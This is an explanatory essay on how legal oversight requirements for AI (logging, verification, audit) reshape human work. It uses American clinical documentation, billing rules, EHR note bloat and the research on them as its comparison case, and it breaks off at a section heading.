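# How oversight requirements for AI reshape the human work around it

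## What are oversight requirements, and why compare AI with medical records?

An oversight requirement is a duty to log, check or audit what an AI system does. It can come from a law, a contract or a company's own policy. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and new rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes that date as the real start of the compliance era for such systems. These duties change the jobs of the people who take them on, most of whom already have other work.

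Suppose a hiring manager in Colorado reads each candidate's work samples, interviews everyone, and also looks at a score that an AI tool has given each candidate. Under rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the manager reviewed substantial other information, had the time to do it, knew the subject and had the authority to decide. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes this example from the rules and adds that most hiring teams have never written down what their review consists of. The rules are not yet final, and a court order has put enforcement on hold. The presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

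The manager may go on interviewing exactly as before, but now also has to leave evidence that the interviews and the reading influenced the decision.

### Logging, verification and audit

Oversight work comes in three kinds, and one hospital scan can involve all of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes a tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews this output and the images, then decides what to do. Other software records the diagnoses so that a senior radiologist can audit decisions later. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time.

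**Logging** is the recording of what a system or a person did, so that someone can inspect it later. Software can record events, such as the arrival of a scan or the probability that the tool gave, but a person has to record reasons. Auditors, regulators and engineers looking for faults read the logs, as do lawyers after something has gone wrong. Probably nobody reads most entries. Automatic records take little work to produce, but somebody has to store them. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision about matters such as a job or a loan, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Whoever handles a case has to spend working time writing the rest of its record.

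**Verification** is a person's check of an AI output, before or after someone uses it. An expert in the field usually does it, because someone who could not do the task will struggle to tell whether the output is right. Whoever relies on the output next often sees only a signature or a click as the result of the check. Regulators have tried to define a real check. Under California's three-part test, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A tool whose users meet the test falls outside California's automated-decision rules, so a business has good reason to be able to show that its users meet it.

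Verification takes expert attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers. Checking them all left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every one and found it frustrating.

An **audit** is an examination of records and practices by someone who did not do the work. The auditor may be a senior colleague, a compliance department, an outside firm or a government agency, and reports to managers, a regulator or a court. An audit involves paying the auditor and takes time from the people who prepare for it. Auditors usually arrive after the work is done, so they have to rely on logs and any other evidence of checking. A radiologist who studied a scan for ten minutes and agreed with the tool may leave the same evidence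 as one who clicked "accept" at once. The careful radiologist has to write something down to show the difference, so a requirement to check can also create documentation work.

There are few estimates of the total cost, and they are disputed. California's privacy regulator estimated that its 2024 draft rules on automated decisions would directly cost businesses $835 million in the first year. MultiState's *California's Proposed Rules on Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports this figure and the state Chamber of Commerce's view that it was too low. In Colorado, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Both chambers represent businesses that would pay these costs.

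It is possible to count hours and fees, but harder to tell whether people judge differently once they have to show their judgment, partly because they cannot show all of it.

### What people know and cannot write down

Tacit judgment is decision-making skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know from thousands of others, but usually cannot say how they do it.

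Doctors often make judgments they can only partly explain. A paediatrician with twenty years in emergency departments might walk past a cubicle, see a feverish two-year-old on a parent's lap, and decide that this child goes first. If a colleague asks why, the paediatrician can give some of the reasons, such as the child's colour, how still the child was, and that the child didn't look up. A new doctor with the same list would still pick out different children, because the list leaves out what the paediatrician mostly relied on, which was how pale and still this child was compared with all the other feverish toddlers the paediatrician had seen.

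Doctors could explain much of what they leave out of a record. A paediatrician may know that a patient's sibling had meningitis last month but not have typed it. A duty to document can bring out this kind of knowledge and help the next doctor. When a judgment is tacit, however, a person asked for reasons will give the ones they can put into words, which may not be the ones that led to the decision.

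Colorado's rules mostly avoid this problem because the evidence they accept is largely about the circumstances of a decision: time, authority, expertise and other material reviewed. But they also accept a departure from the AI's output as evidence of independence, so a manager who disagrees with the score can show independence more easily than one who agrees with it for good reasons. Crenshaw made a related complaint about an October draft, under which agreement with the tool helped to trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that the draft confused correlation with causation and swept in trained reviewers who had reached the same answer on their own. The Chamber has an interest in the matter, but the point seems fair. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered a way around the problem. One of its two proposed standards would have counted a judgment that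 the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. That would help to distinguish independent agreement from copying, though it would add one more thing to write down for every candidate. The department chose the other standard.

### What an American clinic note is for

Doctors have long had duties of this kind, and they meet them in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians write, store and read patient records. It holds test results, scan reports and notes on each visit. According to *Documenting Diagnosis* (Miller, Biro and colleagues, 2024), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, about 80% of the data is unstructured, meaning free text, images and recordings rather than values in fixed fields.

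The clinical note is a message from one clinician to the next, but it has other uses. Suppose a 60-year-old has had a cough for three weeks. The doctor suspects a blood-pressure drug that sometimes causes coughing, changes the drug, and plans a chest X-ray if the cough has not gone in a month. A colleague who sees the patient next needs a note of about two sentences.

The note also serves as a bill. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and private insurers pay for a visit at one of several levels. Until 2021, under the evaluation and management (E/M) rules, that level depended largely on what the note contained. The note is legal evidence too, so if the cough turns out to be lung cancer, a lawyer will search it for signs that the doctor thought of cancer and asked about smoking and weight loss. It is also audit material, because payers can check whether it supports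 the bill and federal quality programmes draw their data from the record. Patients can read the note free of charge under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

These readers need different things from the same text. A short note that gives the doctor's thinking is best for the colleague, while the biller, the lawyer and the auditor have reasons to prefer a complete one. The next reader often cannot tell whether a phrase like "no weight loss" is there because the doctor asked and the answer mattered, or because it was needed for billing or in case of a lawsuit.

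Doubt is hard to record in this system. Miller and colleagues point out that there is no diagnostic code for "I don't know", so a doctor who is unsure may have to choose a provisional diagnosis and find a code for it. The doctor can describe the doubt in free text, if there is time to write it.

### Why medicine is the comparison

AI oversight could also be compared with aviation and nuclear power. Gaube and colleagues note that both fields have decades of research on people who supervise automated systems. Those fields are probably a better guide than medicine to how well a person can watch a machine. But medicine has an unusual amount of evidence on what happens to skilled people who must keep documenting their decisions for outsiders, and the other two fields have less to offer there.

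Federal guidelines have tied payment to the contents of the note since the 1990s. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors financial incentives to adopt EHRs. As a result, millions of notes are now stored in databases where researchers can measure their length and compare their wording. EHRs also keep a time-stamped log of what each user opens and types, so researchers can estimate how long doctors spend on notes without asking them.

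On 1 January 2021, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, stopped using the documented history and physical examination to set the payment level for office visits. Doctors could now choose the level by the complexity of their medical decision-making or by the total time they spent on the visit that day. Researchers rarely get to see a documentation duty relaxed on this scale. The doctors and the software stayed the same when the rule changed, but the pandemic was disrupting clinics in the same months, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

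Medicine also had a form of verification before AI began to draft notes. The Cures Act lets a physician have a human scribe write a note, provided that the physician reviews, verifies and signs it. A physician who signs an AI draft is in much the same position.

The comparison has weak points. A clinic note mainly describes the clinician's own work, whereas a person who oversees AI checks a machine's work. Faas and colleagues describe experts as moving from performing tasks to overseeing AI outputs, and the older evidence from medicine does not come from people in that position. Payment for medical care can also depend on what the note contains, but a hiring manager's pay does not depend on what is in a candidate's file.

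### Software, payment and inspection

That last difference matters because American doctors have had to deal with new software, a payment rule tied to the note and the prospect of inspection, all at once. Complaints about "the EHR" often treat these as one problem, but any one of them could explain the same bad note.

Suppose the note on the cough runs to four pages. The software could be the cause, since templates and copying let a doctor add a page with a few keystrokes. The payment rule could also be the cause, if a longer list of questions and findings supports a higher fee. Or the doctor may be writing with an auditor or an opposing lawyer in mind, and would write the same four pages even by hand and on a fixed salary.

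Each explanation can be tested, at least in principle. If the software is the main cause, notes should grow when a clinic moves from paper to an EHR without changing its billing, and they should be long in countries that use similar software but pay doctors differently. If payment is the main cause, notes should shrink when the payer changes the rule but not the software, which is roughly what CMS did in 2021. If inspection is the main cause, notes should be longer where auditors and courts are active and doctors face a higher chance of being caught out or worse consequences, and a change in fees should hardly affect their length.

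The three causes are hard to separate in practice. The HITECH Act tied payments to "meaningful use" of the software. Software companies designed templates with the billing rules in mind. Clinics fear audits partly because the payer can demand its money back. A single study will seldom isolate one effect, so it helps to ask which of the three varied in each study and which stayed the same.

How much of the medical experience applies to AI depends on why doctors wrote long notes. Software effects should carry over wherever the tools make text easy to produce. Payment effects should carry over only where money depends on what a record contains, which is true of some AI uses but not most. Inspection matters in both cases, because oversight requirements exist so that somebody may later check. The medical experience is a poor guide to what Colorado's hiring managers will do if doctors wrote long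 notes mainly for the fees, and a much better one if they wrote them mainly for the auditor.

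## What did billing rules and electronic records change in what clinicians write?

From the mid-1990s until 2021, a scoring system set the fee for most American office visits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), then called the Health Care Financing Administration, published one version of its evaluation and management (E/M) guidelines in 1995 and another in 1997. Doctors could follow either version, and the two differ mainly in how they count the physical examination. In November 2005, CMS was still telling its reviewers, in *Documentation Guidelines for E&M Services*, to apply whichever version was better for the doctor.

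### How the rules scored a visit

The history, the examination and the medical decision-making all count towards a visit's score. A returning patient's visit has five possible payment levels, and the doctor can normally bill for a level only if two of the three parts reach it. For visits that are mostly counselling, time determines the level instead.

The history and the examination each earn one of four grades: problem focused, expanded problem focused, detailed or comprehensive. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2017), a guide for doctors, breaks the history into four elements:

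- The chief complaint is the reason for the visit, and every note needs one.
- The history of the present illness can include eight sorts of detail, such as location, severity and duration. One to three details make it "brief" and four make it "extended".
- The review of systems is a set of questions about symptoms in 14 parts of the body. One system makes it "problem pertinent", two to nine make it "extended" and ten or more make it "complete".
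- The past, family and social history needs only one relevant item to count as "pertinent".

The weakest element limits the grade, so a doctor who records four details about the illness gets no credit for the fourth if the review of systems covers only one system.

The 1997 version lists examination items, such as listening to the lungs. An expanded problem focused examination requires six items, and a detailed one requires twelve from at least two parts of the body. The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services* (1995) describe these two levels only in words, as a "limited" examination and an "extended" one.

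Billing rules grade decision-making from straightforward to high complexity. The grade depends on the number of diagnoses or treatment options, the amount of data to review, and the risk, and at least two of these three must reach a given grade for it to apply. Doctors look up the risk in a table of examples, which lists gargling as minimal risk, an over-the-counter medicine as low risk, and managing a prescription drug as moderate risk.

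Suppose the 60-year-old with the three-week cough has come to the same clinic for years about blood pressure. The doctor writes that the cough is dry, has lasted three weeks, gets worse at night and is no better with syrup. The patient is not short of breath and has never smoked. The doctor measures blood pressure, pulse and temperature, notes the patient's general appearance and breathing effort, listens to the heart and lungs, and looks at the throat. The doctor plans to replace the blood-pressure drug and order an X-ray if the cough lasts another month.

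The four details about the illness are enough for an extended history of it, and the smoking answer supplies the social history. But the review of systems covers only breathing, so the history as a whole is expanded problem focused. The examination has six items, so it is also expanded problem focused. Decision-making scores higher because the patient has a new problem and an old one that needs a different drug, which an auditor would normally accept as multiple diagnoses, and the prescription carries moderate risk. Only decision-making reaches level 4, so the doctor can bill for level 3.

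If the doctor adds "no weight loss", the note covers a second body system, so the review of systems counts as extended and the history as detailed.

| Part of the visit | Level 3 needs | Level 4 needs | Original note | With "no weight loss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Expanded problem focused | Detailed | Expanded problem focused | Detailed |
| Examination | Expanded problem focused | Detailed | Expanded problem focused | Expanded problem focused |
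| Decision-making | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | Moderate complexity | Moderate complexity |
| Level the doctor can bill | | | 3 | 4 |

In 2019 Medicare paid about $75 for a level 3 visit and about $110 for a level 4 visit, so those three words raised the payment by roughly $35.

A statement about weight in a patient's note earns the same billing credit whether the doctor asked about it or a template supplied the answer. CMS described the auditor's working principle as "If it is not documented, it has not been done."

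The rules offered some protection against padding. CMS told doctors not to choose a level by the volume of documentation, and every service had to be medically necessary. The Texas Medical Association told its members that, for example, performing a comprehensive examination before removing a splinter would not justify a higher code. It also warned that auditors often treated decision-making as the main test. That test would stop the splinter claim but not the cough claim, where the decision-making already supports level 4 and only the history is a line short.

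Brief notes could reduce what doctors were paid. A post on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog (NEJM, 2019) includes an old-style note on a patient with shingles. In 33 words, which a colleague could read in ten seconds, it covers the rash, the diagnosis, the drug and dose, and the doctor's discussion of complications and reasons to come back. Although the doctor had diagnosed a new illness and prescribed a drug for it, the note would probably support only level 2 billing under the E/M rules. It has no review of systems and describes little of the examination.

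Normal findings were the easiest thing to add to a note. The guidelines required doctors to describe abnormal findings, but the single word "normal" was enough for a part of the body unrelated to the complaint. To complete a review of systems, doctors could write up the relevant answers and then state that all other systems were negative. They also had some reason to document more than the minimum, since the scoring was unreliable. According to *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines*, an account of the rules' early years, federal audits found that well-intentioned doctors could code identical services as much as two levels apart.

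The guidelines rewarded long lists of normal findings, but they also offered ways to write less. For example, a doctor could cite an earlier review of systems by its date and note that nothing had changed, rather than paste the old list into the new note.

### Longer notes and less typing

Note bloat is the growth of clinical notes through copied, imported or templated text. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured it at Oregon Health & Science University in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. They analysed 2.7 million notes on office visits, written between 2009 and 2018 by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties. The median note length grew 60%, from 401 words to 642.

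To measure repetition, they compared about a million of these notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient and counted the words that recurred in the same order. The median share of repeated words rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. By 2018, in 38 of the 46 specialties, more than half of the typical note repeated the previous one. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* reports similar redundancy, 61% in outpatient progress notes and 68% in inpatient notes.

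Epic, which makes the university's record software, estimated higher growth. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that an analysis by Epic's staff found notes had doubled in length over nine years. Rule and colleagues point out that Epic gave its estimate without describing its methods.

For 2017 and 2018, the data also show how each character was entered into the note. In 2018, clinicians typed an average of 29% of a note's text, while 56% came from templates and 15% was copied. Notes with a larger share of templated or copied text were longer.

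The cause of the growth is harder to establish. The university had used the same record system since 2006, and the E/M scoring rules stayed much the same throughout the decade, so neither a move from paper to computers nor a new scoring rule can explain the increase. The old rule may still have contributed, if doctors or the people who designed their templates got better at meeting it. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) found in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* that notes also kept getting longer on average after the 2021 reform.

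Payment seems to explain some of the differences between notes. Rule and colleagues found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after adjusting for factors such as the author's experience. Doctors may be writing more to reach the higher billing level, but the notes could also be longer because level 4 patients have more wrong with them.

Payment explains other differences less well. Trainees wrote notes 26% longer than other doctors did, although trainees earn a salary and don't collect the fee for the visit. Doctors who joined the university later also wrote more. For the same sort of visit in the same calendar year, a doctor who started in 2018 would have written notes 26% longer than a similar doctor who started in 2005. Rule and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps new doctors adopt the templates in use when they arrive and never learn to write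 shorter notes. The study is observational and covers one university, so it cannot separate the effects of software, payment and inspection.

In hospitals, where doctors write a note on the same patient every day, they type even less. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, summarises a research letter by Wang and colleagues on 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. Like Rule and colleagues' figures on text sources, these measure what the software made possible. They don't compare these clinicians with doctors who had the same software but a different payment rule.

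In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) followed an intensive care unit at the university in Oregon from 2017 to 2022. Notes by residents (doctors in training) grew by 21%. The share of text that residents typed or dictated halved, from 18% to 9%, while the copied share rose from 42% to 56%. Neither the software nor the 2021 payment reform can account for the change. Senior doctors on the unit used the same software, but their notes grew by only 2% and they copied no more than before, and the reform covered office visits, not hospital visits. Workload may be part of the explanation, since residents typed a smaller share of each note on days when they had more notes to write.

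Copying can also make a note wrong. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes with orders, test results and medication records, and found 521 errors in 149 of them. One note stated that the team was withholding a sedating drug that the patient was still receiving. Most of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. The reviewer did not check typed text, so it is unclear whether typing would have produced fewer errors. Longer notes did not contain more errors overall, but out-of-date statements were somewhat more common where residents had copied a larger share of the text.

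### The same software in other countries

Doctors abroad write shorter notes than American doctors using the same software, which suggests that the software is not the main cause of long notes. Downing, Bates and Longhurst, three American doctors who sometimes helped hospitals at home and overseas introduce record systems, noticed that colleagues in Australia and Singapore were looking forward to the software that Americans complained about. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports their finding from Epic data that American notes were on average about four times as long as notes in other countries. They published the figure in an editorial, and it did not come from a controlled comparison of similar patients and clinics.

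In 2019, clinicians at 348 American health systems that used Epic spent an average of 90 minutes a day actively working in the software, compared with 59 minutes at 23 health systems in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania. The Americans spent 41 of those minutes on notes, and the others spent 31. Automated sources supplied 77.5% of the text in American notes and 60.8% elsewhere. The differences remained after adjustment for the type and size of the organisation and its daily number of patients.

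These comparisons come closest to holding the software constant, and they make it unlikely that software alone explains the length of American notes. Software probably did make the extra text quicker to produce. American notes were several times as long as those abroad, yet American clinicians spent only about a third more time on notes each day, though this contrast is rough because the two figures come from different data. Neither American clinicians nor those abroad typed most of their text.

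But doctors in Oregon and Denmark face different auditors and courts as well as different fee rules, so the comparison cannot show how much of the extra text they wrote to meet fee rules and how much they wrote in case of an audit or lawsuit. The doctors' training and patients also differ, and the few foreign hospitals that buy Epic may not be typical of their countries.

Some evidence suggests that a new reader alone can make clinicians' notes longer. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change* compares cancer doctors' notes from before and after their patients could read them. Progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or roughly five sentences, but first-visit notes and letters did not change significantly in length. Billing is unlikely to explain the increase. However, clinical notes were getting longer generally, and a simple before-and-after comparison makes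 it difficult to rule out that trend as the cause.

### When a diagnosis raises the payment

The best evidence on payment concerns diagnosis codes, not the text of notes. Some people on Medicare choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan more for members who are likely to cost more, which it predicts using a risk score based on their recorded diagnoses. Private plans therefore have a reason to want more diagnoses, and more serious ones, on record. In traditional Medicare, a diagnosis does not affect most payments to doctors. Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billing codes make the same patients or visits appear.

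Healthier people may choose private plans, so simply comparing the risk scores of people in private plans and traditional Medicare would be misleading. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) looked at whole local markets instead. When people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, the area's population stays the same, so its average risk score should too, provided that both record illness in the same way. If private plans make the same people look 10% sicker and a tenth of the area's members switch to them, the area's average score rises by about 1%, though nobody's health has changed.

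Geruso and Layton used such shifts to estimate that a person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than it would be in traditional Medicare. They calculated that this adds billions of dollars to public spending.

Their design isolates the effect of payment better than any of the studies of note length, because it compares the same populations under two payment systems, and electronic records are common in both. Inspection varies somewhat, because insurers also hire people to search charts for missed diagnoses. They do so because the diagnoses bring in money, so it is reasonable to count the searches as part of the payment effect. The result applies less directly to clinic notes, because an insurer gains from the diagnosis itself, whereas a doctor under the E/M rules gained from listing questions and findings, most of them normal.

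Geruso and Layton measured the gap in risk scores between private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare. Either over-recording in the private plans or under-recording in traditional Medicare could produce that gap, so a higher score is not necessarily false. For example, a doctor in traditional Medicare might treat a patient's kidney disease for years without entering the code, while a private plan would make sure it was entered.

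### Did fuller notes describe real care?

Defenders of longer notes can make the same point about the E/M rules. Doctors have always done things they did not write down. The doctor who wrote 33 words about shingles may also have taken the patient's temperature and asked about other illnesses. If a payment rule leads that doctor to record those things, the note gets longer and the fee rises, but the record also becomes more accurate.

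A concordance study tests whether a record is accurate by comparing it with an independent observation of the visit. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, carried one out in two emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. Trained observers followed residents into the room, made audio recordings and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist. The residents knew they were being observed but believed the study was about how they used their time. When they learned its real purpose, three of the twelve withdrew their data, which left nine doctors and 180 visits.

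If a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers assigned it in the doctors' favor, to raise the number of systems discussed and lower the number documented. Even so, the median note documented a review of all 14 systems, while the median recording had questions or answers about five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap came from the statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the confirmed share was 54.2%. The confirmed share for the physical examination was 53.2%.

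The table shows how many documented examinations observers could not confirm. The unconfirmed entries were concentrated in parts of the body that had little to do with the visit.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose and throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
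| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient came in with stomach pain, the doctor had nearly always done any abdominal examination recorded in the note, but observers usually had not seen the doctor examine the ears, nose or throat when the note described them.

The doctors documented more than observers confirmed in the review of systems and the physical exam, where the E/M rules made it easiest to add a normal finding. The median totals also met the billing thresholds. A complete review of systems needs at least ten systems, and the doctors documented a median of 14 but discussed five. A comprehensive general examination under the 1995 guidelines needs eight organ systems, and the doctors documented a median of eight while observers confirmed 5.5. This pattern suggests that billing rules may have influenced the notes, but Berdahl and colleagues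 did not collect the billing codes, so they could not test whether the extra entries raised anyone's fee. They also could not measure how much of the text came from templates.

The researchers chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference. The same residents worked at both and documented in much the same way at each. The confirmed shares were similar even though almost every observed visit at one hospital had a scribe and none did at the other. The doctors seem to have carried their habits between hospitals rather than responded to either one, although both hospitals belonged to the same training programme and may have taught the same habits.

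"Unconfirmed" also does not always mean "untrue". An observer could miss a quick look at a patient's throat, or be out of the room when the doctor went back. A senior doctor also signed the final note and may have examined the patient separately. On the other hand, the three doctors who withdrew may have had worse records than those who stayed. The percentages come from nine trainees in one programme, so they are a poor estimate for American medicine as a whole.

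The results partly support those who defend fuller notes. About half of the documented examination had taken place, including nearly all of the part that mattered most to a patient with stomach pain. But the study has no comparison from before 1995, so it cannot show how much care doctors used to leave out of their notes, or whether the rules led them to ask and examine more. Doctors could honestly reach the higher billing level by doing the extra examination, and some presumably did. The notes that Berdahl and colleagues checked were least reliable where they described parts of the body that had little to do with the patient's complaint.

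## Did they change how clinicians reason?

A doctor who reasoned well can still produce a padded note. The doctor treating the three-week cough may have suspected the blood-pressure drug within a minute, asked the few questions that would test the idea, and let a template fill in the rest. Or the doctor may have read questions off the screen in order and not thought of the drug until the patient mentioned it. Both visits could produce the same four-page note, so researchers cannot distinguish them from notes alone, however many they study.

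Researchers need more than the finished note to study how clinicians reason. They can film visits, ask clinicians to talk through their thinking, have experts judge decisions, or take the software away and see what changes. Few have done so, and the most striking result comes from a single physician.

### From paper to computer and back

*Impact of a computer-based patient record system* (Patel, Kushniruk and colleagues, 2000) studied physicians in a diabetes clinic that used a structured computer record. The software had separate fields for the patient's main complaint, past history, present illness, test results and possible diagnoses. Physicians could fill them in with an electronic pen or a keyboard while talking to the patient.

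The researchers followed one physician closely. They compared ten of the physician's computer records with ten of the physician's paper records, matching each pair on factors such as the patient's age and type of problem. After the physician had used the software for six months, they asked the physician to use only handwritten notes for the next five patients.

The computer records contained more about past medical history, which the software prompted clinicians to enter, and more information relevant to the possible diagnoses. The paper records better preserved how the illness had developed. On paper, a clinician might write that a patient's blood sugar was steady until a move to night shifts in March, after which the patient began skipping meals and having low readings before dawn. In a structured record, the same facts could become separate entries for occupation, diet and low blood sugar,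 and the next reader would have to work out that one led to another.

When the physician went back to paper, the five new handwritten notes were closer to the computer records in structure and content than the physician's earlier paper notes had been. Part of the change remained without the screen in view, so the screen's layout alone does not easily explain it.

Patel and colleagues also compared the records of other physicians in the clinic, who recorded more about the main complaint on the computer and more about the present illness and the review of systems on paper. The researchers worked in Canada, outside the American billing rules, so their results concern software rather than payment. An American doctor might be surprised by the result for the review of systems, which was one of the easiest parts of an American note to pad. The results suggest that what physicians add to or leave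 out of a record depends on what the particular form prompts them to enter.

To see whether the visits changed as well as the notes, the researchers filmed 20 visits by two physicians. The less experienced user of the software tended to ask questions in the order they appeared on the screen. The expert user also took some structure from the screen but followed its order much less. *Digital technology in medical visits*, a 2023 review, describes a related problem in general practice, where alerts and empty fields compete with the patient for the doctor's attention.

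The same research group had seen doctors follow the screen when interviewing simulated patients in a laboratory. Experienced users sometimes asked questions to test a suspicion and sometimes worked down the list on the screen. One novice relied heavily on the list and found almost everything relevant, but also collected many irrelevant findings and pursued wrong diagnoses. A list can free a doctor's attention for weighing the evidence, provided the doctor already has some idea of what to look for.

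Patel and colleagues concluded that technology has a "profound influence" on how people think, which is more than their data can support. They studied only one physician's return to paper and had no comparison with anyone who had stayed on paper for the same six months. The five patients came right after the period on the software, so the effect may have faded within weeks. The physician may also have learned a new way to lay out a page without thinking any differently about diabetes. The filmed visits are better evidence on whether thinking changed, because they show the software affecting the questions asked, but they involve only two people.

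### What clinicians said they had lost

Varpio and colleagues (2015) studied a large children's hospital before and after it introduced an EHR. They watched clinicians at work, interviewed them, analysed documents, and had them describe their thinking during a task or just after it. They used grounded theory, in which researchers alternate between collecting and analysing data, and build their explanation from what they find rather than testing one chosen in advance.

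The clinicians repeatedly mentioned "building the patient's story", which meant forming a working picture of how the patient is now, which parts of the history matter, what patterns have appeared during care, and what should happen next. They considered this a vital skill and thought that both the patient's safety and their own credibility with colleagues depended on it.

Clinicians reported that the EHR made the patient's story harder to build. It split up facts they needed to see together and gave them fewer and smaller spaces for free text. As a result, they could no longer read how and why colleagues in other professions had done things. A nurse might see that a physiotherapist had ended a session early, for example, but not that the child had seemed frightened rather than short of breath. Clinicians needed more time to put the story together, and the team no longer shared the same understanding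 of it.

This account of how a record can affect reasoning is plausible, and the researchers observed clinicians at work as well as interviewing them. But it comes from one hospital whose staff were adjusting to new software, and a study of this kind cannot show whether more children received a wrong diagnosis. In *Understanding the perceived role of electronic health records and workflow fragmentation* (2023), emergency clinicians similarly complained that the way the software organised information did not match the way they thought.

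Nurses interviewed for *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer* (2025) said nearly the opposite. They liked having diagnoses, treatments and allergies in one place at handover, and felt that this helped them get oriented with a patient they had never met. The difference may lie in the task. A nurse starting a shift needs to find certain facts quickly, while a team trying to work out why a child is not improving needs to know how the facts are connected. These nurses were also comparing their system with earlier ones that had made them enter the same information repeatedly. Still, one nurse seemed to want the patient's story too, saying that "a mini patient progress summary" would really help with an unfamiliar patient.

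New software does not always change much. For *No paper, but the same routines*, Lium, Tjora and Faxvaag (2008) interviewed 18 physicians at two Norwegian hospitals that had withdrawn their paper records, and found that old ways of working persisted.

### Does writing the note help a doctor think?

Pamela Hartzband and Jerome Groopman, doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that electronic records make it too easy to lose focus on the patient. KevinMD's *Don't assume electronic records equate to patient safety* (2008) summarizes their argument that doctors who paste one another's notes lose the benefit of a fresh look at the patient and skip the work of deciding what is most relevant. They also argued that records fill up with test results whether or not they matter for the current problem.

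The argument depends on the thinking that writing a note from scratch requires. The doctor has to choose which facts matter and explain how they fit together. Sometimes they don't fit, and the doctor has to think again. If a template or yesterday's note has already filled the page, the doctor can still do this thinking but doesn't have to.

*How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) applies the same idea to trainees. For generations, limited space on paper forced young doctors to learn what to leave out. Frayha asks how learning on copied notes instead might harm trainees' reasoning, but doesn't measure that harm.

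If writing fixes a case in a doctor's mind, doctors who keep paperless records should remember less about their consultations. *The electronic patient record in primary care* tested this by comparing general practitioners who used paperless and paper-based records. It found no support for this prediction or for the researchers' other expectation, that paperless records would contain less. Recall is only one part of reasoning, however, and typing one's own note is a smaller change than accepting a page of imported text.

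Frayha also describes two attempts to make writers choose again what to include. Interns who tried a template limited to relevant data finished their notes earlier, and readers had a good impression of the notes. In the other project, medical students attended a session on note-writing and then used a short template with little automatic text. Their notes were 35% shorter than a control group's and scored better for accuracy, organisation and clarity. Both templates prompted writers to enter the relevant findings by hand.

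These results fit Hartzband and Groopman's argument, but they measure the quality of notes. The students may have reasoned no better than the control group and only learned to show their reasoning. They also received the session and the template together, so either could explain the improvement.

### Copied text and missed diagnoses

Copying could lead to a missed diagnosis in two ways. A doctor who pastes in "cough, probably viral" for the third time may not ask whether a virus should have cleared up by now. A colleague who reads the record later may take the three entries as three separate judgments, though only the first recorded one.

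Clinical notes contain plenty of copied text that could mislead a reader. Frayha cites an estimate that a physician who sees ten patients a day might have to review at least 85 pages of single-spaced text in nearly 700 notes. Grattan and colleagues found that the copied parts of residents' notes in the Oregon intensive care unit often contained errors.

It is harder to show that copying notes has led to missed diagnoses. Singh and colleagues (2013) reviewed 190 diagnostic errors in primary care at two American health systems. Doctors had pasted earlier notes into the visit record in about 7% of these cases. Reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in roughly a third of those, or less than 3% of all the errors in the study.

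That suggests a small direct effect, but the figure could be too low. Reviewers can spot a wrong statement that a doctor copied, but not a question the doctor didn't ask because the old text was there. The figure also comes from visits that ended in an error, so it does not show whether visits with copied notes go wrong more often than others.

### Prompts and fixed fields

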